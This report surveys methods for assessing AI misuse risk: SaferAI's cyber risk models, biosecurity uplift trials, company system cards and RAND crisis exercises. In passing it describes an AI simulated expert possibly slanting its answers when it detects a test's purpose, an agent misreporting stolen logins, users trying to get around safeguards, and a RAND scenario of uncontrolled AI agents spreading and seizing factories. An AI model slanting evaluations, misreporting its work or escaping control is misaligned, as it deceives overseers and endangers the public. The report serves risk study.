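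The team also used a rough approximation to convert real test scores into a level of ability. On BountyBench, the best system the team knew of in October 2025 had solved five of the 47 tasks, which the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

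### What the estimates showed

For seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than at baseline. It increased most for payment fraud by a lone amateur, because the simulated experts thought AI already helped criminals research their victims and write convincing messages. The estimated risk rose significantly further with AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks.

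AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no factor dominated across the scenarios. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest driver. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks would raise the risk of arrest, which AI does not reduce. The paired ransom scenarios gave no clear sign that AI helps criminals move on to larger companies, and the results for power cuts were mixed.

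The two exceptions were espionage by a leading state and ransom attacks on large companies, where the estimated risk fell below the baseline. According to the simulated experts, the AI of 2025 might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But part of the decrease occurred because they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the mean even if the most likely value stays the same. The decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI made these attacks less dangerous.

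The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the size of the damage, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. They also disagreed about what limits crime, a question that a benchmark of technical tasks can't settle. Some expected AI to bring in new groups that lacked technical skill. Others replied that skill was not the main barrier to becoming a ransomware service's customer, because criminals also need money and a reputation. LockBit, for example, had asked new customers for a deposit of one bitcoin.

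Some answers suggested that the task was too demanding. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline figure, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

The simulated experts could be compared with people in only one scenario. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, these differences could make the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk more than ten times the simulated one. If the same pattern holds in the other eight scenarios, their results are also lower than human experts would estimate. The human estimates are uncertain too, since they depend on nine people who happened to be available. In an earlier SaferAI test, the simulated estimates closely followed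 those of one group of human experts but not those of a second.

To test whether expert review catches errors in the baseline, Murray and colleagues gave a reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the supporting reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test was very small. A reviewer with only a 50% chance of spotting each false value would catch all three one time in eight. The test also covered only baseline values, for which there are past cases to consult, and not the estimates of what AI would change.

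The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions and thinks comparisons, such as which scenarios or steps deserve more attention, are more useful. It also assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't respond. It left out AI companies' safeguards because determined attackers could still get round most of them, and new defences because it expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

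The "current" AI in the results is now more than a year old. Cybench scores rose from about 20% in early 2025 to about 55% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that autumn. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete has kept doubling every five months, the rate Narayan cited to Parliament, it grew about sevenfold between October 2025 and December 2026. OpenAI has also placed Astra at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The estimates for AI that masters both benchmarks are therefore probably a better guide to today's risk than those labelled state of the art. But the benchmarks can't measure abilities beyond their hardest tasks. To keep the risk models useful, the team would need harder tests and a new round of expert estimates.

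### Familiar attacks and missing routes

The prevalence rule favours attacks that planners already know about. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and report that experts suggested much stranger combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars. But they argue that novel scenarios would probably make up a fairly small part of the total risk over the next 12 months.

Those 12 months are now over, and the reply looks only partly right. In July 2026 a group of AI agents running on OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, and the team's scale of human operations doesn't cover that kind of attacker. Ordinary crime may still have caused far more financial damage during the year. But a small share of expected losses can contain most of the catastrophic risk, so a planner worried about catastrophes has less reason to accept the rule than an insurer setting next year's premiums.

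Entirely new attacks are also hard to fit into the calculation. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero, so somebody has to estimate the new number of attempts from scratch. The authors say that completely unforeseen attacks need a different approach. They also recommend modelling rare, extreme losses separately, because experts tend to leave them out when asked for an average and a range around it.

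Another objection to splitting an attack into steps is that the more precisely analysts define each step, the more likely they are to overlook other ways of completing it. Suppose an attacker has three independent ways to complete a step, with success rates of 30%, 20% and 20%. The chance that at least one works is about 55%, but an analyst who misses the third will estimate 44%. If the analyst makes the same mistake at every step of a six-step attack, the estimated chance of overall success will be about a quarter of the true figure.

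Murray and colleagues recognise the problem and try to limit it by not splitting a step when choosing among its possible routes would add more error than asking experts about the step as a whole. An expert may know how often attackers succeed at something without being able to list every method. Murray and colleagues therefore use broad steps for the most capable attackers, whose methods are often unknown. The rule is sensible, but it moves some of the difficulty to the experts, who have to consider many possibilities at once.

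The team could also have added a small probability for routes that nobody had listed. This is a standard feature of such models and closely resembles Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. The team set it to zero for simplicity, which biases the estimates downwards. Changing it would be easy, although someone would have to choose the value.

Checking the results against events is harder. The team proposes publishing some predictions before controlled trials of AI assistance, and comparing others with what security companies observe. One of its risk models predicts that once AI masters BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks, enough for analysts to notice. A rise wouldn't prove that AI was the cause, because policing, ransom payments and defences also change. But if AI mastered BountyBench and attacks per group stayed flat, the team would have good reason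 to revise its estimates.

### Three other approaches

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three co-authors (2025), describes a more systematic search for hazards. According to Jackson and colleagues, assessors using the method examine an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it has the means to do, and the areas of life it could affect. They consider how these aspects interact, and how the system's competence or incompetence could cause harm. They then trace pathways forwards from the system and backwards from the possible harms.

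This search doesn't start from attacks that are already common, so it is better suited to finding unfamiliar ones. Murray and colleagues object that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The criticism is fair, but it applies to the next stage. A planner could search this way first, then apply SaferAI's rules and record which scenarios the prevalence rule removed.

Wisakanto and colleagues also estimate likelihood more coarsely, by multiplying the chances that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. They place the result in a wide band, then combine it with severity to assign one of ten risk levels. Suppose the three chances are 90%, 5% and 5%, which gives 0.225% overall. If AI made misuse twice as likely, the result would rise to 0.45%, which could easily fall in the same band. The wide bands reflect how little anyone knows,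 but they can hide the uplift that SaferAI is trying to measure.

Chin maps pathways without assigning numbers. The method covers six catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, weapons, and sudden and gradual loss of control. For each one, a flowchart leads from a hazard, through an event, to its consequences. Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
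| Intent | Is the harm deliberate or accidental? |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something dangerous, or fail at something useful? |
| Entity | Does the risk come from people, AI or both? |
| Polarity | Is one agent involved, or several interacting? |
| Linearity | Does the harm follow a direct chain, or involve feedback and cascades? |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved, or spread to others? |
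| Order | Is the harm a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier one? |

A planner can derive general safeguards from the dimensions and more specific ones from the flowcharts. If a harm is deliberate, for example, a company can check who its customers are, regardless of the attack they might be planning. A planner could use these results without waiting for probabilities, but couldn't use them to decide which of two safeguards prevents more harm. The linearity dimension also shows where SaferAI's calculation fits best, because multiplying the chances of successive steps works for a direct chain but poorly describes a crisis in which failures feed back on one another.

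The third alternative, which Jackson and five co-authors proposed earlier in 2026, uses a larger Bayesian network. SaferAI's risk models are also Bayesian networks, but they are simple and each follows one attack. Jackson and colleagues' network maps the wider system, including defences, and estimates the probability that an AI-enabled threat has crossed a set risk threshold. Crossing it could trigger an audit or a pause in the AI system's release. Jackson and colleagues note that a standard network can't represent feedback loops, such as attackers adapting to a new defence and defenders then responding. The number of conditional probabilities needed for an event also doubles with each yes-or-no cause, so an event with five causes needs 32 and an event with ten needs 1,024. SaferAI struggled to get 50 estimates per round from each of nine experts, so a detailed network would need either simplifying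 assumptions or much more data.

### What 22 experts left unresolved

Twenty-two specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed these problems at a workshop, and Jackson and colleagues published the findings in September 2026. Murray and Wisakanto co-wrote the paper, so it is partly the developers' own account of what their methods still lack.

The participants did not agree on which structure suits which kind of risk, or on how to handle connections between factors. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten, so most current risk models treat the factors as independent. This assumption is hard to defend for AI, since a system that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others.

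They also questioned how much detail the available evidence could support. A more elaborate risk model may look more precise while depending on weaker guesses. Since any set of scenarios covers only part of the risk, many current methods may give only a lower bound on it. Planners can still use a lower bound to compare safeguards, but not to show that a system is safe enough to release.

There was some agreement that the field needs several risk models rather than one. If two models give very different estimates of damage but rank the same safeguard first, a government has better grounds for choosing that safeguard than for trusting either estimate. This supports SaferAI's intended use of its results. However, models that rely on the same experts or benchmarks may produce similar results because they share a mistake.

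Participants disagreed about using AI systems as simulated experts. Simulated experts cost little and are readily available, which helps because few people know both AI and a field such as biosecurity well. But using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems is circular, and a more capable system might detect the purpose of the questions and slant its answers. Policymakers may also trust simulated experts less than human ones, even where they predict equally well. Participants were also unsure whether superforecasters could judge highly technical steps.

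The participants thought that an organisation shouldn't both advise a developer on a risk model and audit it, but they didn't agree on which institution should do the audit. They favoured giving detailed scenarios only to trusted technical bodies and sharing general findings more widely. They didn't agree on how often to update a risk model, although most thought that new evidence, such as a much stronger AI system or a novel attack, should prompt a revision.

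The hardest problem is validating the risk models, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. Even the baseline is becoming harder to observe, because there will be fewer recent attacks without AI as attackers start to use it routinely. Jackson and colleagues suggest that researchers may eventually be able to measure uplift only by comparing how well recruited participants do with and without AI.

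## Testing biological scenarios with red teams and controlled trials

Biosecurity researchers already measure uplift by comparing recruited participants with and without AI, the method that Jackson and colleagues expect others to resort to. Each study tests only part of an attack.

### Turning a claim into a test

The claim that AI would help someone carry out a biological attack is too broad to test, so researchers choose one step in the scenario, such as planning the attack, finding the necessary information or doing the laboratory work. The most useful step to test is usually the one that stops most would-be attackers today, because help with an easy step changes little.

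Researchers also choose who takes part. A novice and a virologist start with very different knowledge and skills, and AI may help one much more than the other. The comparison group usually has the internet but no AI, so that the trial measures what AI adds to a search engine. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so that the groups differ in talent or motivation only by chance. They also need a measure of performance, such as a score for a written plan or the share of people who complete a physical task.

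Suppose 30 of 100 novices complete a task with AI and 20 of 100 complete it with only the internet. The uplift from AI is 10 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Without the internet-only group, the organisers might credit AI with all 30 successes.

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker, use the AI and judge how much it helped. They can cover far more of a scenario in a few days than a trial can, but there is often no comparison group, so they have to guess how they would have done without the AI.

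### Planning, information and laboratory work

The best-known public studies each tested a different step. Mouton, Lucas and Guest's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024) reports a RAND study in which teams planned fictional attacks. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of access to information. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a test of novices in a real laboratory.

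| Study | Who took part | AI tested | Result with AI, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 groups of three | Two chatbots, 2023 | No measurable change in risk |
| OpenAI | 50 experts and 50 students | GPT-4, 2023 | Accuracy higher by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, neither statistically significant |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Leading models, mid-2025 | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6%; ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |

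In the RAND study, each group spent up to 80 hours on its plan, according to a summary by AI CERTs, a certification company. Some groups had only the internet, and others also had one of the two chatbots. Judges scored the plans on a nine-point scale, and those written with a chatbot averaged 0.22 points lower. With so few groups, one unusually able team could shift the average by more than that, so finding no measurable change does not show that the chatbots had no effect. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that neither RAND's findings nor OpenAI's were conclusive, and that both studies were more useful as guides to designing better ones.

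OpenAI's participants worked alone for about three hours on five tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks, and its graders did not know who had used AI. The experts may have gained more than the students because of the model they used rather than their expertise. They had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards.

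A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it. OpenAI made many comparisons, so it set a stricter standard for each. It noted that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only overall accuracy. Each group also had only 25 people. If scores had a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure), the 95% confidence interval for a gain of 0.88 points would run from a slight loss to a gain of about 2 points. OpenAI added that the usual statistical rules are designed mainly to limit false alarms, but in a safety test a missed danger may do far more harm.

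OpenAI also learned that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected. Yet bioterrorism is rare, so the main obstacle is probably something else, such as laboratory skills or access to a laboratory. This made OpenAI's trial less informative about the whole scenario, because it had tested finding information, a step that might not stop many attackers.

Both 2024 studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are about three years old. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the eight-week laboratory trial, which directly tested the suspected obstacle. Participants with almost no laboratory experience attempted five tasks representing part of the work of producing a virus, and three of those tasks made up the core sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual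 safety filters. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people at most.

Only nine people finished all three core tasks, four in the AI group and five in the internet group. The interval around that result is so wide that AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. There were some signs that AI helped, as the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. On one of those, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that staff recorded.

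After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This estimate deserves less weight than the main result, which came from an analysis they had specified in advance, because researchers have more freedom to choose a flattering method once they know the data. Still, it suggests that very large effects were unlikely with the models of mid-2025.

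### What a null result can mean

AI may have made no difference to whether novices finished. Many specialists found the result somewhat reassuring, and the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues lowered their risk estimates. But a trial can produce the same result for other reasons.

One limitation of the trial is its size. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 153 people would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, and so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

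Another possibility is that the models were not good enough yet. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) is a reanalysis of the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks by researchers from SecureBio and RAND. It concentrates on one of the core tasks, in which people had to make choices at a computer before starting the practical work. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so the practical work looked like the main obstacle.

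According to the notebooks, only 29 people had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Counting only those people, the success rate in the practical part was 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The 29 may have been more able than the others, so the whole group might not have reached 41% even with good advice. Even so, the models' mistakes explain part of the null result. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

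People may also fail to get the most out of a model. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A determined attacker might spend longer learning to use the model, or use better tools built on top of it. However, participants who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, so more practice might not help.

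Or the trial may have tested the wrong step. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. If most attackers fail because they can't obtain materials, the trial could not have shown whether AI helps them do so. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors stressed that it directly addressed only one threat model, a novice doing laboratory work. AI helping a team of experts develop something new is a different threat and much harder to study, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

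### Why success on one step is not enough

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which novices worked entirely at a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The effect was large and clear, but it didn't appear on every test. On the test that required long written answers, novices with AI scored 0.53 and those without it scored 0.58.

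The computer trial and the laboratory trial, published within days of each other, show how much results can depend on which step is tested. Suppose an attack has five independent steps and a novice has a 20% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.032%. If AI made one step certain to succeed, the overall chance would rise only to 0.16%, because almost everyone would still fail at one of the other four.

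Small gains on every step can multiply, as they did in SaferAI's ransomware calculation. If AI made each of the five steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the overall chance of success would be more than five times as high (1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4), about the same improvement as making one step certain. Planners therefore can't dismiss a modest average gain. But gains don't always compound this way. In their combined analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.4 times for a typical task but only about 1.3 times for the three core tasks together.

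### How one company used the evidence in 2026

Companies once relied on written tests of biological knowledge to rule out danger, since a low score could show that a model was too weak to help an attacker. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI systems had come close to the maximum score on most public multiple-choice tests, but a high score doesn't show that a model would help an attacker in practice. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the gap between what such tests measure and the real-world risk.

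Large trials are too slow to run before each release. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. A company often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still reliable. That would suit models that a company hosts itself, because the company can tighten the safeguards if a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected. It would be less useful for models that people can download, because the company can't tighten the safeguards on copies they already have.

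To test individual releases, companies rely heavily on expert red-teaming, sometimes with smaller trials. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, lists two uplift trials in biology. Biologists with PhDs scored 64% on average with AI and 37% with only the internet, although graders considered none of the plans fully workable. This result is more worrying than those of the 2024 studies, but it concerns written plans that nobody tried to carry out.

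Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, shows how such evidence informs a decision. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. It reaches the second if it could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons.

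Specialists worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. The panel was small and its ratings varied widely, so the result depends heavily on which specialists took part.

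Anthropic also had five biologists, two of them specialists in the relevant field, work on a defensive problem for 16 hours, each paired with an expert in using AI. The teams with a field specialist scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but this is weak evidence of uplift because no team attempted the task without AI. In the Active Site trial, people with AI lost confidence in its usefulness over the weeks, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

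Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the first threshold. It treated this model as if it had, and kept the protections from earlier models, including filters that block dangerous requests. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not reached the second threshold. Reviewers had found few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only an expert would notice. Anthropic still restricted some advanced biological uses. It released Fable 5.1 to the general public and limited direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions, to people and organisations it had vetted.

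The tests therefore mainly informed the decision about the second threshold. They had little effect on the basic safeguards, which would have applied whether the experts' median was 1 or 3. This fits the METR post's advice that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because building reliable filters takes months. Anthropic reached the same two conclusions three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, describes the same division between a public version with strong biological safeguards and a version for approved organisations.

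### Misuse that has already happened

Planners can also compare a scenario with what people have done. Cyberattacks provide the clearest cases, because they are common and leave records. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-backed group that had used Anthropic's coding tool and broken into a small number of its targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The AI also made mistakes, such as reporting that it had obtained login details that did not work.

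That report was enough to show that AI could do most of the work in a real intrusion, but it does not measure uplift because an incident has no comparison group. A state-backed group might have broken into the same organisations without AI, perhaps more slowly or with more staff. The report also provides little evidence about less skilled attackers. Nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from such reports, since a company sees only its own customers and finds only some of those who misuse its models.

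According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, Anthropic published a 154-page report in September 2026 with case studies of scientific researchers who had used its models to develop biological weapons. These cases provide evidence about who might attempt such misuse, which trials with volunteers cannot. They also suggest that planners should pay more attention to trained scientists, since the largest laboratory trial recruited only novices. How much the AI contributed in those cases is a separate question.

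### Who runs the tests, and what they keep secret

OpenAI and Anthropic both tested their own models and then decided whether to release them. A company that wants to launch a product has a reason to find that the risk is low. It could also gain from the opposite finding, because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. Many companies have published no trials at all. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, with 8 to 10 people in each group and the consultancy Deloitte as grader. (The list does not count OpenAI's 2024 trial.)

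The Active Site trial was also linked to the industry through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, which helped fund it and had a representative on its advisory board. The funders were consulted about the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, an independent statistician assigned participants to groups, and the people who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. These precautions make it difficult to influence a result, whoever pays for the trial. Expert red-teaming has fewer such protections, because the experts know they are using the company's model and the rating is a matter of judgement.

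Outside review can help. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and had access to non-public material. Anthropic did not publish a comparable outside assessment of its biological findings when it released Mythos 5.1, although those findings relied more on opinion.

OpenAI published its design and scores but justifiably withheld its full list of tasks and its marking scheme, because a set of dangerous questions with correct answers is an information hazard. It gave each task a different biological subject so that participants could not combine their answers into one plan. It also checked participants' criminal records and had them sign confidentiality agreements. A larger trial would have given a clearer answer, but OpenAI kept it small partly because every participant learns something about creating a threat.

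When the details of a trial are secret, readers can't tell whether the tasks were realistic or whether the graders marked them sensibly. From the published figures of the Active Site trial, for example, it seemed that 56 people had chosen the right materials. SecureBio and RAND could correct this in their reanalysis only because they had the notebooks and transcripts. Companies could give vetted outsiders the same kind of access to their own trials without publishing anything that would help an attacker.

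## Crisis exercises run by RAND and by AI companies

A controlled trial can show whether AI helps a novice complete one step of an attack, but not how a government would respond if the whole attack succeeded. Wasil and colleagues had to imagine the response in their three emergencies, including the employee who doesn't know whom to call. In a tabletop exercise, organisers describe a fictional crisis to people who hold senior posts or know those jobs well, and record what they decide. RAND has run several such exercises on AI, using a format called "the Day After".

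### How a "Day After" exercise runs

The current American version takes two hours, according to *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Ten to 16 players act as the president's most senior security advisers. They need no preparation, and they represent their departments' interests but don't have to imitate the real officeholders. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, who has called the meeting.

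A specialist briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and answers their questions. In the first turn, the players work out what the crisis means for the country, discuss options from their fictional staff and agree on advice for the president. The scenario then moves forward in time, and the situation is usually worse. After another briefing, the players advise the president again. At the end, the facilitator asks them how well their first decisions have held up. Some sessions add "backcasting", in which players consider what someone could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

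Notetakers record the discussion. RAND analysts later compare the notes from several runs to look for the questions that decisions depended on, the abilities players wished the government had, and the response plans ("playbooks") it would need.

RAND developed the method in the early 1990s for the US Air Force, to explore how Washington might respond to the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises, set in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia. In all, 239 people took part in at least one. Groups of 6 to 12 wrote memos to an imaginary president at three points in the story. They began on the day of a critical change in the nuclear situation, then moved to the day after someone had used a nuclear weapon. Finally, they went back to "the day before", months or years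 earlier, and considered which policies might have made the crisis less likely or less damaging.

The RAND team had considered a survey, which would have made answers easy to compare. They rejected it because percentages might have looked more precise than they were, and the answers would have depended too much on the wording. The team also rejected two-sided games, in which some players would have acted as the new nuclear power, because each game might have taken a different course. In a Day After exercise, everyone advises the same government and the organisers decide what the adversary does. This makes runs easier to compare, but no opponent can surprise the players with a move the organisers hadn't thought of.

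Millot and colleagues wanted to identify the main schools of thought in Washington before the debate began, and did not claim that their findings had "statistical relevance". One school was "virtual abolition", the idea that the major powers should give up all but a handful of their nuclear weapons so that they would be better placed to stop other countries from acquiring any.

### Three exercises with European officials

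RAND Europe used the format for exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), published on 1 July, reports the results.

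In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The state has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so ministers have some influence over the company. In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, with the same abilities and few safety constraints. The government's influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem.

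The officials struggled to decide whether they were in a crisis, and spent time debating this instead of responding. Criminals attack computer systems every day, and nobody had agreed how fast or how widespread the attacks must be before they become a national emergency. If a country normally had 100 serious attacks a week and the number grew by 10% each week, it would more than double in eight weeks, although no week would look very different from the one before. National risk registers score how bad a chosen scenario would be, but they don't give ministers a way to recognise when a real series of attacks has become that bad.

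Participants wanted governments to agree on triggers in advance. A trigger could be a certain number of hospitals offline at once or days without card payments. Any fixed figure will sometimes be wrong, and if it is too low, ministers would be called in for ordinary crime. But ministers can override a poor trigger, and a rough one would at least make them discuss the response.

The officials also had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT themselves. They depended on the developer's voluntary and possibly biased account of the model's risks. Their earlier support for the company made it harder to act against it, because doing so meant admitting that government oversight had failed and accepting the political and economic consequences. Participants wanted independent technical staff who could evaluate models, and they saw public funding and procurement as ways to get more information from developers.

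In August the European Commission gained powers over AI companies that close part of this gap, but the national cabinets in the exercise do not hold those powers. Using them is also slow, as the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic show, and a cabinet facing daily attacks would need answers much sooner.

National agencies also had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. Participants thought specific advice to the most exposed organisations would be more useful than broad public warnings or silence. They debated whether to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. They found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

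### Acting before anyone knows who attacked

Unlike the European officials, who knew that criminals were behind the attacks, players in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario have to advise the president before anyone knows who or what is responsible. RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and Smith and colleagues published the results that October.

The scenario begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. The deaths alone would fall below the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, but players had to consider whether the country was at war.

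The players' advice depended on who or what they thought was behind the attack. If they suspected China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected an AI agent outside anyone's control, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so players in every run wanted the government to get better at tracing AI-enabled attacks.

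They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Players in all four runs doubted that the government could shut down such machines on a large scale. They wanted to know which ones were most at risk and how to work with the companies that made them.

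In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and they don't communicate. In every run, players wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, and a channel to Beijing set up before any crisis.

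Two of the groups discussed what to ask of the public and couldn't agree. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Only one group raised the possibility that the agents had compromised the telephone and internet networks, in which case the government would have needed another secure way to coordinate the players' other recommendations.

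The European and American groups faced different problems but reached some of the same conclusions. Both wanted more technical expertise in government, a better idea of which infrastructure was most exposed, and international arrangements in place before a crisis. The American players noted that most AI talent works in the private sector, so the government might have to rely on partnerships with AI companies. That could leave officials dependent on developers again, as they were with FlowGPT. The groups' agreement gives these recommendations some support, but RAND organised both sets of exercises, and almost any group facing a cyberattack on infrastructure would ask which infrastructure was vulnerable.

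RAND has used the format for other AI crises. A later *Infinite Potential* report on a scenario called Viral Uplift lists capabilities that include monitoring how AI capabilities spread and detecting biological threats earlier (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

### Repeated play in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, a game by researchers linked to Cambridge and Oxford, has rival teams, whereas a Day After exercise puts everyone on the same side. Usually two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies, all seeking to develop extremely powerful AI. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its AI research effort without knowing what the others have chosen, and it can keep its own choices secret. The facilitator then works out what happens, partly by judgement. If a team develops AI as transformative as farming or the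 steam engine, a dice roll usually helps determine whether that AI is safe.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies usually raced each other, and emphasised safety to governments while often neglecting it themselves. Teams spied on one another and stole AI models or research secrets. Governments tended to react late. Rivals sometimes negotiated near the end, but players often broke these hurried agreements. Some games ended in cyber or military conflict.

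The designers concluded that a good outcome almost always needs coordination between companies or countries with strong reasons to compete. Players had the best chances when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on ways to check compliance. Running the game also made the designers more worried that a race over AI could lead to war.

Some of these patterns come from the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. Slow governments in the game are therefore weak evidence that real governments would be slow. The players' failure to negotiate until late in the game is more informative, because the rules allowed them to start earlier.

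### What AI companies have rehearsed

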